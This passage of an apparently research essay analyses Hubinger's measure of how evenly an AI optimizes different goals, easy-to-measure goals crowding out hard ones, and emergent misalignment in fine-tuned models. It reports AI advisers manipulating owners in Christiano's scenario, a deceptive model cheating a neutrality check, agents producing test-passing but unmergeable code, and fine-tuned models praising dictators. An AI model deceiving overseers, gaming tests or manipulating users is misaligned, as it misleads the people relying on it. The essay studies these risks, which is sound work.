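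This scores one action. To score a whole model, Hubinger uses an idea from Jessica Taylor, whose theorems on coalitions Christiano had relied on. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes her *quantilizer*. A quantilizer sorts the possible actions by utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10 percent. If q is 1, it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero, it gets closer to always picking the best action.

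Taylor meant quantilizers as a safety measure. Suppose an AI has to make money on the stock market and its utility function doesn't account for crashes. An AI that maximises utility might cause one. A quantilizer whose base distribution is the behaviour of human traders will seldom cause one if human traders seldom do. A 0.1-quantilizer makes any action at most ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so the expected harm is also at most ten times as high.

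Hubinger uses quantilizers only as a measuring stick. Given a model M and a goal U, he looks for the fraction q* at which a quantilizer does as well as the model, and defines

optimization power of M for U = −log₂ q*.

A model with a score of 10 bits is therefore about as good as a quantilizer that draws from the top thousandth. The fraction q* has to be the largest at which the quantilizer is at least as good as the model, although Hubinger describes it as the smallest. A quantilizer gets better as its fraction shrinks, so every smaller fraction would qualify too.

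He also suggests thinking of a quantilizer as drawing 1/q actions at random and keeping the best, which is approximately right. The best of ten random actions is on average about 9 percent of the way down from the top, while a random pick from the top tenth is on average 5 percent down, a difference of less than one bit.

Finally, a system, or a procedure for training systems, has *compatibility with strategy-stealing* if its scores for the goals people might want to give the AI are close together, as measured by their standard deviation. The table shows two invented systems with two goals each.

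| | Revenue | Social good | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 20 bits, roughly the best of a million random policies | 5 bits, roughly the best of 32 | 7.5 bits |
| System B | 10 bits, roughly the best of 1,000 | 10 bits, roughly the best of 1,000 | 0 bits |

Both systems may be intent-aligned, since both may be trying to do whatever their owner asks. System B passes Hubinger's test. System A has more bits in total, but an owner who lets it run a company should expect it to find far better policies for revenue than for any other goal.

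A system with 5 bits for each goal would also pass the test, even though A is at least as good at everything, because the test measures only how even a system's abilities are. Weakening an AI's ability to earn revenue until it was no better at that than at social good would satisfy the test too, which is more or less what Shah suggested when he asked about holding back. Whether that would help depends on how much the stronger ability harms the weaker goal by taking resources from it.

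### Why compare ranks?

Hubinger had earlier tried a more direct measure, which he called *value-neutrality*. For each goal, he took the value of applying an AI's optimization procedure to it, subtracted the value of doing nothing, and found the standard deviation of these gains across goals. He adapted this from a measure of side effects by Alex Turner and colleagues, which averages the size of an action's effects, good or bad, on many goals.

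At first Hubinger also ignored whether the effects helped or harmed a goal, until Turner pointed out the mistake. A procedure that helps one goal by 5 points and harms another by 5 would have had a standard deviation of zero, as if it treated them equally. With the signs included, the gains are 5 and −5 and the standard deviation is 5.

Comparing gains requires a common unit, such as a rate for converting dollars of revenue into points of social good. Hubinger assumed that somebody had already done this conversion. A commenter also pointed out that an AI can easily change the number of paperclips in the world but cannot change the number of perpetual motion machines. If the set of goals includes both, even a perfectly fair procedure will seem to favour paperclips.

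Ranking policies removes the need for a common unit to compare progress on different goals. Doubling a company's revenue may be fairly easy, while the best possible policy might reduce deaths in war by only a few percent. An AI that finds a policy in the top millionth for each goal scores 20 bits on both, however different the results are.

Yudkowsky's version of the score uses only the ranks of outcomes, so it can give a worse action a higher score. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes, worth 0, 3 and 4. One action always leads to 3. Another gives an even chance of 0 or 4, so it is worth only 2 on average. The probability of getting 3 or better by chance is 2/3, so the safe action scores 0.58 bits. The gamble scores 1.58 bits when it succeeds and nothing when it fails, so it averages 0.79 bits.

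Hubinger's version gets this case right because it compares average results before computing a fraction. A quantilizer that draws from the top 7/9 of the outcomes averages exactly 3, so the safe action scores −log₂(7/9), or 0.36 bits. The gamble scores zero because it does worse than a purely random choice, which averages 2.33.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review from 2023, looks for a measure that accounts for the size of differences but doesn't depend on the units of utility. Its attempt fails because adding one terrible outcome that could never happen can make the score arbitrarily low. The same researchers later listed six properties a good measure should have, such as giving a higher score to whichever action has higher expected utility. They proved that only expected utility on a different scale has all six. So any measure that adds something new, as Hubinger's does, must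 lack at least one of them.

Equal scores also don't guarantee equally good results. A policy in the top thousandth for revenue might capture nearly all the available revenue, while one in the top thousandth for social good might achieve very little of what is possible, if truly good policies are rarer than that. System B would then pass the test, but its owner would get much more of the possible revenue than of the possible social good.

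### Where the definition strains

For some goals, the best options are all equally good. If the top 0.1 percent of policies all serve a goal equally well, even a perfect AI can't score more than about 10 bits for it. A comment under *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the extreme example of an AI that only wants a certain coin not to land heads on its next flip. Even if it vaporised the coin and searched the universe to confirm it was gone, it would score only about one bit. If the same AI also scored 20 bits for revenue, the test would show a strong bias, even though the AI couldn't have done any better with the coin.

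Hubinger therefore considers only goals for which a smaller q always gives a better quantilizer. Taken literally, this rules out any goal that many policies achieve completely. Ranking plans by their chance of success helps, because a plan that keeps a family safe with 99.9 percent probability is then better than one that does so with 99 percent.

The base distribution matters even more, because it determines what counts as doing well by chance. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Toby imagined two tasks that each require writing 10 million bits. In the first, every bit has to match the one before, so only two answers are correct. In the second, the bits have to form a pleasant song when played as a music file, and far more answers are correct. If all strings are equally likely, the second task therefore takes fewer bits of optimization, even though it is obviously harder.

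To deal with this, Hubinger suggests using a *universal prior* as the base distribution, which gives more weight to simpler policies. Roughly, each additional bit in the shortest program for a policy halves the policy's probability. A string of 10 million zeros has a very short program, so it is quite likely by chance and scores few bits. A good song probably needs a much longer program.

But a policy can count as simple in this technical sense even if it fills trillions of pages. As one commenter noted, if somebody in a universe with very simple laws wrote the policy down in a prominent place, a short program could specify it by describing the universe and giving the policy's location.

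Changing the base distribution can reverse the result of the test. Suppose only one random program in a million does as well as System A at revenue, but one human manager in 32 does. System A then scores 20 bits for revenue against random programs and 5 bits against managers. If its score for social good is 5 bits either way, it fails the test against programs and passes perfectly against managers. Neither choice is obviously wrong, since the first measures how much work the AI has done and the second measures how much it adds to what people could already do. A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* thought that finding the right default distribution was the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but a distribution that reflects this already includes how hard each task is.

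A universal prior also distorts the test because some goals take longer to describe than others. Suppose one algorithm works equally well for every goal once someone writes the goal into its code. The algorithm takes 1,000 bits, "make money" takes 50, and a full description of a good society takes 3,000. If no shorter program does as well, the scores will be roughly 1,050 and 4,000 bits. The test would show a large bias towards the good society even though the system is unbiased.

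A commenter suggested correcting for the length of each goal's description, and Hubinger agreed. On this reasoning, the correction has to subtract the length from the score, which leaves 1,000 bits for both goals. Without the correction, the test could also miss a real bias, because an AI with equal uncorrected scores for both goals would be much worse at pursuing the more complicated one.

### Which goals, and at what cost

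Hubinger says the set should contain the values we might want AI systems to pursue. It can't contain every possible goal, since hardly anyone wants an AI that is as good at spreading diseases as at curing them. Someone has to decide what to include, and in a unipolar takeoff that may be the owner of the dominant project. If the owner includes only their own goals, the AI could be equally good at pursuing each of them and still be useless for other people's goals.

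Adding harmless goals can also hide a serious failure. Suppose a system scores 10 bits for each of 99 ways of making money and zero for a hundredth goal, justice. The standard deviation is only about 1 bit, although the system can do nothing for justice. Hubinger allows for a distribution over goals instead of a plain set, so important goals could count for more, but someone would have to choose the weights. Reporting the lowest score as well as the spread would make such a failure easier to see.

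The score also ignores the time and computing power the AI needs to find a solution, as commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained. This matters a great deal if goals compete for compute. If an AI can reach 10 bits for both revenue and social good, but needs a hundred times as much compute for the second, it will seem even-handed only to an owner with unlimited compute. The test would have to give the AI the same compute for each goal to be useful inside a dominant project.

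Another commenter suggested looking at how hard it is to redirect a system from one goal to another. Two training procedures might produce equally capable systems for every goal, but systems from one might need only a new instruction to change goals, while systems from the other might need months of retraining. Whoever controlled the second kind would have a reason to keep it on its current goal, even if Hubinger's test found no difference between the two procedures.

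### Could anyone run the test?

Nobody can compute a universal prior exactly. Yudkowsky offered exact optimization power as a "gold standard" for judging more practical methods, and never expected people to calculate it for most real problems. Estimating a score by trial and error also takes a lot of work, because a tester has to try out, or at least simulate, about a million random policies to find even one as good as a 20-bit policy, and about a trillion for 40 bits.

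Researchers can do better in small, artificial settings. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) presents a measure of how far a system can be understood as optimizing a given goal, which researchers can compute for small decision problems. This is close to Hubinger's topic, but running a company is a larger problem than these.

A rougher test could use people as the base distribution. If an AI ran a simulated business better than 999 out of 1,000 managers, its score for revenue would be about 10 bits. For social good, the testers would need to rank 1,000 proposals by how much each would improve society, and they might not agree even decades later. The test is therefore hardest to run for goals that are difficult to measure, which are the ones Hubinger fears AI will neglect. If testers used an easier substitute, such as survey answers, they would measure only the AI's ability to improve those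 answers.

Hubinger had hoped to avoid testing by looking inside the model. If researchers could split it into an objective and a neutral procedure for pursuing objectives, they could check each part separately. An overseer could then let the AI use strategies too complicated to justify step by step, as long as it could prove that they didn't favour some values over others. Shah doubted that the two parts would separate cleanly, or that a procedure could be neutral regardless of its environment. Another commenter worried that a deceptive model would produce whatever made it seem neutral during the check. Hubinger answered that the check should examine the model's internal algorithm instead of its output, but conceded that a model that plans ahead might still cheat.

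### A misleading name

Hubinger's definition keeps the symmetry of the board games, but applies it to the goals that one AI might pursue instead of to the players. The definition involves no stealing and doesn't require a rival. Hu thinks "strategy-stealing" is a poor name even for Christiano's version, and uses it only because other people already do.

"Value-neutrality" describes this better, but it can also mislead, since it sounds as if the AI has no values or doesn't care what people use it for. An AI could refuse to help with murder and still be equally good at helping with everything its users ought to want.

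## How easy goals crowd out hard ones under a single owner

Hubinger's main example is an AI that obeys Sundar Pichai. Pichai wants Google to make money, and he presumably also wants other people to be happy, his family to be safe and the world to be in a generally good state. The AI is much better at making money than at achieving his other goals. Hubinger thinks current training methods already produce this kind of imbalance, because they work better for *easy-to-measure goals*, such as revenue, than for *hard-to-measure goals*, such as a good society.

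Because the AI earns so much, Pichai might give it a great deal of money, compute and authority, even though his other goals will lose out in the long run. Hubinger suggests that he might not notice what is happening, or that he might have little choice because Google has to compete with other companies that use similar systems.

If Google dominates completely, it has no such competitors and Pichai can afford to earn less. Competition may still have shaped the company and its AI before then. But he can fail to notice the drift even without rivals, so this is the part of the example that applies to a dominant project.

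It isn't obvious why a single owner would end up with a result he dislikes. All tools are better for some purposes than others, and this usually does no harm.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A simple model shows what has to go wrong. It is an invented illustration, not Hubinger's own. An owner has a fixed amount of compute to divide between several goals, and the best division depends on three things:

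- the weight w of each goal, which is how much the owner cares about it;
- its ease a, which is how much progress a unit of compute buys;
- the elasticity of substitution s, which is how readily the owner accepts more of one goal in place of another. If s is zero, the owner wants the goals in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If s is very large, only the weighted total matters.

If goal i gets xᵢ units of compute, it makes aᵢxᵢ units of progress, and the owner's satisfaction is

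U = [Σ wᵢ(aᵢxᵢ)^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1)).

(At s = 1 this formula breaks down, and a weighted product takes its place.) Under the best division, one more unit of compute adds the same satisfaction whichever goal gets it. Otherwise the owner could gain by moving a unit from one goal to another. What an extra unit adds is proportional to wᵢ × aᵢ^((s−1)/s) × xᵢ^(−1/s). Setting this equal for all goals and solving for xᵢ gives

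share of goal i ∝ wᵢ^s × aᵢ^(s−1).

The exponent of a is s − 1, so an easier goal can get either a larger or a smaller share. The table shows the best way to divide 100 units of compute between two equally weighted goals when revenue is three times as easy as social good.

| s | Compute for revenue | Compute for social good | Progress on revenue | Progress on social good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37 | 63 | 110 | 63 |
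| 1 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | 75 | 25 | 225 | 25 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 270 | 10 |

The easy goal gets more compute than the hard one if s is above 1. At s = 1, the split doesn't depend on how easy each goal is. Below 1, the hard goal gets more, because the owner wants both goals to progress roughly together and the hard one needs more compute to keep up. Hu's example, in which the AI adds up two scores and spends everything on revenue, is the extreme case, where s is very large.

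Better technology can therefore raise or lower revenue's share of the compute, depending on s. Suppose the AI becomes ten times as good at earning revenue and no better at anything else. If s is 2, revenue's share rises from 75 to 97 percent. If s is 0.5, it falls from 37 to 15 percent, because the company can now earn plenty with less compute. For most people, s is probably low when the goals are very different, since hardly anyone would think that a larger profit made up for their family being in danger.

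Whatever s is, the owner gets the division of compute they want. Someone with s = 3 who gives social good a tenth of the compute has got the best result by their own standards, though other people may have good reason to object. Pichai ends up worse off by his own standards only if he misjudges what the AI's work achieves, small differences compound, or he can't undo the result later.

Misjudgement alone may not lower Pichai's satisfaction much. Suppose the two goals are equally easy, but he thinks revenue is three times as easy because his accounts include the profits but not the damage to customers' trust. With s = 2 and equal weights, he gives revenue 75 units when he should give it 50, which lowers his satisfaction by about 7 percent. If he overrates revenue tenfold, the loss is about 21 percent. Both losses are much smaller than Hubinger's example suggests.

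### When differences compound

The losses can be larger if the AI reinvests what it gains. Suppose Pichai sets aside two equal budgets, one for revenue and one for social good. The revenue budget grows by 30 percent a year and the social good budget by 10 percent. After ten years, they are 13.8 and 2.6 times their starting size, so the revenue budget makes up about 84 percent of the total. After twenty years, it makes up 97 percent.

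The budget for social good is 2.6 times what it was, but its share of the total has fallen from a half to about a sixth. If Pichai can buy more compute at a steady price, the social good budget can buy 2.6 times as much as before. But if both budgets compete for something in fixed supply, such as a limited number of chips or the votes of a legislature, its smaller share means it can buy less.

Fast revenue growth might even help the slower goal, because money is flexible influence and Pichai could earn first and improve the world later. Over ten years, 2 units become 27.6 if he puts both budgets into revenue and 5.2 if he puts both into social good. Earning first is better as long as he keeps more than 19 percent of the money's value when he switches to social good.

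So compounding harms Pichai only if the switch comes too late or wastes most of the money. It could come too late to undo permanent losses, such as the extinction of a species. Other goals need patient work, and spending ten years' money in one year won't produce trustworthy courts. After a decade of advice from an AI that is very good at business, Pichai may also no longer see why he wanted to switch.

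### Workers with several tasks

Economists have studied a similar problem with human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) ask how an employer should pay someone when only some parts of the job are easy to measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

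Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. They imagine a homeowner who hires a contractor. Finishing on time is easy to measure, while courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice are not. They assume the job is worthless to the homeowner if the contractor ignores these qualities entirely.

1. On a fixed wage, the contractor still does some work, because people enjoy working up to a point. Within that limit he doesn't mind how he divides his attention, so he divides it as the homeowner asks.
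2. With a bonus for finishing on time, an hour spent on speed earns him more than an hour spent on anything else. He tires equally from both, so he puts all his attention into speed.
3. The unmeasured qualities then get nothing, and the job is worthless. The homeowner does better without the bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

An employer should reward a measurable task less strongly if it competes for the worker's attention with tasks that are hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this helps explain why incentive pay is less common than simpler economic theories predict.

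Unlike the contractor, Pichai's AI has no interests of its own. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that if worker and employer share the same objective, the employer can get the best possible outcome without incentive pay. Their result therefore doesn't show that an intent-aligned AI would neglect Pichai's other goals.

It applies better to the training that produced the AI, where the developer's reward signal works much like pay. If the developer can score passed tests but not sound judgement, training will mostly improve whatever helps to pass tests. The finished AI may be willing to help with everything but be much better at some tasks than others. The developer can't copy the homeowner's solution either, because a model that gets the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from the reward.

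### Goals missing from the objective

A goal that nobody can score may be left out of an AI's objective. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask when such an omission is disastrous. In their model, a person cares about L features of the world and always prefers more of each, but an AI optimizes an objective that includes fewer than L of them. The features draw on the same limited resources, so beyond some point the AI can raise one only by lowering another.

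One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They value the sum of these four quantities, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they tell the AI to maximise only revenue and engagement quality.

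Suppose that revenue and engagement quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the AI shifts resources, all four reach 5 and the total rises to 20, the highest possible. Anyone judging the AI by these early results would think it was working well. But the AI can still increase its objective, so it continues until revenue and engagement quality are at about 7.07 each and the other two are at zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

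In this example the losses are limited, because pushing diversity or well-being below zero wouldn't free any more resources. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that under certain conditions the losses can be arbitrarily large.

- For any level of satisfaction, the possible states of the world that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that if the AI pushes the world too far in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable.
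- At least one feature that the objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough.
- The AI must keep optimizing the same objective towards its limit.

Under these conditions, the person's satisfaction eventually falls below any given level, provided the neglected feature can fall low enough. This doesn't depend on which optimization method the AI uses or which features the objective mentions. The condition about closed and bounded sets is both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind.

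The result doesn't apply if the AI can hold every neglected feature constant, because then any gain on its objective is a real gain. It also doesn't apply if the owner can keep changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the owner can then improve things step by step by always naming the features that matter most at the time. This works only if the AI doesn't waste resources or prevent the changes, and changes the world slowly enough for the owner to react. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper beside Taylor's work on quantilizers, as an argument for limiting how strongly an AI optimizes.

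Pichai can give his AI new instructions every morning, but he won't know to change them if he can't tell that something is getting worse. The owner in the model can tell, because he sees the value of every feature, including those the objective leaves out. Pichai can see Google's revenue to the nearest dollar but has only a vague impression of whether the world is in a good state.

### Getting what we can measure

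Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) explains why AI might widen the gap between easy-to-measure and hard-to-measure goals. Suppose a campaigner wants Bob to vote for Alice. The campaigner can try many messages and keep those that work, or predict Bob's behaviour and search for whatever will sway him. Now suppose a friend wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. No quick experiment shows whether that help was any good, so the friend has to understand the question. Because AI can try an enormous number of strategies, it helps the campaigner far more than the friend.

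Christiano gives other pairs of easily confused goals. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and raising somebody's wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing their real control over resources. For a while, progress towards both goals in a pair may go together. Later, police might lower reported crime by suppressing complaints, and companies might raise profits mainly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. When investors tried to use their growing profits to affect the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded.

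People would notice some of these problems and improve the measures. But Christiano expects improving them to become too complicated for human reasoning, so that it too depends on trial and error and easy measures. In this scenario, which he calls "going out with a whimper", there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a while.

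He mostly describes a world with many companies and states, but he adds that in a fast enough takeoff, much the same basic problems would occur within one AI lab. His argument is therefore also relevant to a dominant project.

However, Christiano is describing what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment. The advisers in his story manipulate the investors they work for, which Pichai's AI wouldn't do deliberately. Hubinger takes from Christiano only the idea that AI will be much better at pursuing some goals than others. He argues that this imbalance can be harmful even if the AI is trying to help.

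Both arguments depend on how much easier it is to pursue easy-to-measure goals than hard-to-measure ones. Easy-to-measure goals have always had this advantage, and people have coped with it reasonably well. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which doubts that the scenario is likely enough to worry about, summarises Christiano as claiming that the advantage is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. Whether this is true is at least partly an empirical question.

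### What happens in software

The best evidence comes from programming. Automatic tests can check whether a function returns the right answer, but they can't easily check whether the documentation is clear or whether other programmers can maintain the code.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed all of the original developers' tests in 38 percent of its attempts. METR's researchers then read 15 of its submissions and judged that none was good enough for the projects to accept without changes. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but by METR's rough estimate those four still needed an average of 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a whole task.

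A commenter on a forum copy of *METR Research Update* warns against taking its exact numbers too seriously because the sample is so small. The commenter also calls Claude 3.7 Sonnet perhaps the most notorious model for ignoring what users intend. METR adds that both projects have unusually high standards, so the agent might do better elsewhere.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) later made a larger comparison, covering five models and 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems. METR asked four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, to review 296 AI-written changes, along with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. METR didn't tell them which were which.

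The maintainers approved only 68 percent of the human changes, so METR adjusted the AI's scores to allow for their strictness. A model with a 34 percent approval rate, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI's changes that had passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests.

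METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do better. Each had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after review, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may perform differently.

If training mainly improves what tests can score, the gap between test scores and maintainers' approval rates should grow over time. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than approval rates, but considers this weak evidence. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference is 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality, which the tests don't score, and this suggests that training can also improve such qualities.

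Tests can also underrate an AI. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a correct solution that works differently. METR looked for such mistakes in a small sample and found them in only one of 27 tasks.

METR's results are what we would expect if training on automatic scores favours whatever the scores measure. But METR didn't compare models trained in different ways, so the results can't show that training is the cause. Clear documentation and tidy code might just be harder to produce in a single attempt.

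Much depends on whether developers can train AI on work that has no checkable answer. One method is to use another language model as a judge and reward whatever it approves of. METR says that if this works well for subjective tasks, the gap is less likely to be a lasting barrier. A commenter on the forum copy thinks reward models, which are trained to predict how good an answer is, have already solved the problem, citing Google DeepMind's polished solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But a mathematical proof is much easier to judge than a plan for a better society. Goel and colleagues also found that language-model judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, so training on those marks could strengthen the mistakes they share.

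### More code, but not more use

If a company judged its programmers by how much code they wrote, AI would seem to have made them far more productive. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks commits, or saved changes to a program, by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits by 40 percent. The total increase was 140 percent with interactive coding agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents.

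The gains are much smaller for finished products. Releases of new software rose by only about 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the study. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in the number of new apps but no increase in total use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, since the AI speeds up only some steps and the others still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means extra AI effort is a poor replacement for human effort. The shrinking gains aren't direct evidence that AI is bad at hard-to-measure work, because releases are nearly as easy to count as commits.

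If two inputs are equally important and have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, making one of them 2.8 times as large raises output by only 24 percent. Even an unlimited amount of that input would raise output by no more than 26 percent.

This elasticity concerns inputs, while s in the budget model concerns the owner's goals, but a low value has a similar effect in both. Once coding is cheap, the owner gains little from more of it and has good reason to fund whatever is delaying the product. Easy work then doesn't crowd out hard work, as long as the owner tracks whether people use the software. An owner who looks only at commits would keep paying for more code.

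### Would the AI warn its owner?

If the AI is capable enough to run much of Google and is trying to do what Pichai wants, it should tell him that his other goals are falling behind. Carl Shulman raises a similar objection to Christiano's scenario in a comment on *What failure looks like*. He thinks people with fairly aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage, such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If people had already lost the power to do this, he thinks they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. So he expects one of these extremes rather than a long decline.

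Shulman was responding to Christiano, who had just explained what he expects. Christiano thinks people will probably solve intent alignment well enough to avoid a catastrophe. If they fail, he thinks they will most likely still have prevented the most obvious failures, such as AI that kills people or tampers with sensors, at least for a while. He had already agreed that the decline could be short, with AI taking over perhaps about a year later.

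The objection works against the simplest version of Hubinger's example. The AI can easily measure how it spends its own compute, even if it can't measure how good the world is. It could tell Pichai every month that 84 percent of his resources now serve revenue, up from 50 percent ten years ago, so he would notice the drift unless he ignored the figures.

But the figures don't show whether the drift is a mistake, because whether a 75 percent share for revenue is right depends on the owner's goals. To advise him, the AI would have to estimate how much good the same resources could have done elsewhere. It may be bad at this, so it might honestly reassure him and be wrong.

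Still, warning someone about a problem takes less skill than solving it, just as a critic can recognise a bad novel without being able to write a good one. Even an AI that couldn't judge the state of the world could say that it didn't know, and a careful owner might then keep some resources in reserve. So the objection succeeds if the AI is reasonably good at recognising the limits of its own judgement.

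Training could weaken that ability. If developers reward advice that users like, an AI may get better at making people feel certain than at informing them. These two goals are another of Christiano's pairs, the first easy to measure and the second hard. An intent-aligned AI wouldn't mislead Pichai on purpose, but its training might have made it confident about things it had never learned to judge. Good warnings about the distant future are also hard to score, because nobody can check them until much later.

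Pichai must also be willing to accept a smaller total to act on the warning. Suppose that at the end of every year he again divides his resources equally between revenue and social good. His total then grows by 20 percent a year, the average of 30 and 10. After ten years, social good has 6.2 units instead of the 2.6 it would have had without the yearly transfers, but his total is 12.4 units instead of 16.4. A dominant owner can accept the smaller total, but if he had a rival who started with the same 2 units and put everything into revenue, the rival would have 27.6.

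## Competition inside a model during training

A dominant owner is free to protect his slower goals, but he has to use an AI whose abilities and dispositions come from training. Hu suggested that competition for a key resource also occurs during training, both between the solutions that training might find and between the parts of a network. The scores that developers use as rewards also compete with each other.

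A neural network is a long formula with millions or billions of adjustable weights. In gradient-based training, a computer runs the network on some examples and calculates its *loss*, a number that is higher the worse the answers are. For each weight, it then works out how much a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. These slopes make up the *gradient*. The computer moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new examples many thousands of times. The network is like a ball rolling downhill in a landscape with one dimension for every weight. The valley where it comes to rest depends on where it started and on the shape of the ground.

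### Which solution training finds

Networks with very different weights can do equally well on the training examples but behave differently on other inputs. Hu treats these solutions as competing to be the one that training finds. Their key resource is the size of their *basin of attraction*, the region of starting points from which training leads to them. The basins of solutions that behave alike can be added together. Hu imagines that 20 times as many settings of the weights produce an unsafe policy as produce the policy the developer wants. Even if each setting for the wanted policy had a basin five times as large, training from a random starting point would still lead to the unsafe policy 80 percent of the time (odds of 20 to 5).

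Region size could also explain the older observation that training tends to find simple solutions. Suppose a network consisted of ten on-off switches. A simple rule that needs two switches in particular positions leaves the other eight free, so 2⁸ = 256 settings produce it. A complicated rule that needs seven leaves three free, so only 2³ = 8 settings produce it. The simple rule is 32 times as common, even without any explicit preference for simplicity. But a rule that is simple for a network may not seem simple to people. For a network, "give harmful answers" might be simpler than "give harmful answers about medicine and good answers about everything else".

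Something like this seems to happen in *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared.

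A model trained on insecure code can fit the data with a narrow solution (write bad code) or a general one (be harmful), and training often finds the general one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that Soligo and colleagues found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises the argument that the general solution is more stable, has a lower loss and is more influential in the data from a model's initial training.

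A solution with a large basin should be stable, since small changes to the weights would leave the network in the same basin. Lower loss is a separate advantage, because a deep basin can be narrow. Basin size affects how likely a random starting point is to fall inside the basin, but fine-tuning starts from a particular trained model, so what matters is which basin contains that model.

Zhang and colleagues tried to find a narrower solution by training a Qwen model on risky financial advice several times, each time with a different schedule for the step size. A run with lower loss and better behaviour on other topics might have reached a different valley. They found no large difference of this kind between runs, and the largest one shrank as they added test data. However, they point out that all the runs may have ended in the same valley, and changing the step size schedule is only one way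 to look for another.

The model may instead have learned part of the general solution before this training begins. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes an account in which insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant. Models have already learned about such characters from human writing, so training only has to shift the assistant towards one of them.

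Nadaf tested a version of this idea on a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf gave the model the same responses twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after describing the speaker as cautious. The resulting differences in the model's internal activity were similar across four unrelated fields, including code. When Nadaf removed this shared pattern throughout fine-tuning on harmful data, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent of answers to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

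This is good evidence that fine-tuning drew on something already in the model. But removing the pattern also eliminated the narrow behaviour the data were meant to teach. If the two solutions were simply competing, we would expect the narrow one to take over once the general one was blocked.

Nadaf's measurements of the loss also don't support an explanation based on region size. The loss curved upwards about seven times as strongly in the directions associated with the bad disposition as in random directions, so it rises steeply there rather than staying flat. This doesn't refute Hu's idea, because the curvature at one point doesn't determine the size of a whole basin. All of Nadaf's results come from one model.

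Some researchers doubt that a single general solution exists. Li, Dai and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026) studied 12 combinations of model and harmful training data. They measured how far each of 822 test questions was from the training data in the original model's internal representation. The further a question was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

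Li and colleagues also rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the content the same, which reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. They then compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different versions of one model. The directions in the versions trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical. The similarity between the medical version and one trained on insecure code was −0.04, so the two supposedly general dispositions had almost nothing in common.

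The effect may also be fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but largely because the examples differed in length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the cause of the broad generalisation is contested, and that measured rates change substantially when different judges score the same answers. There is therefore much better evidence that a narrow bad lesson often spreads than that region size is the reason.

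Unlike rival agents, which exist at the same time and respond to each other, most possible solutions never exist, because training follows a single path through the landscape. They can't bargain, save resources or copy the winner. The developer, however, can change the whole landscape by choosing different data, as Betley and colleagues did by presenting their code as teaching material.

### Which reward shapes the model

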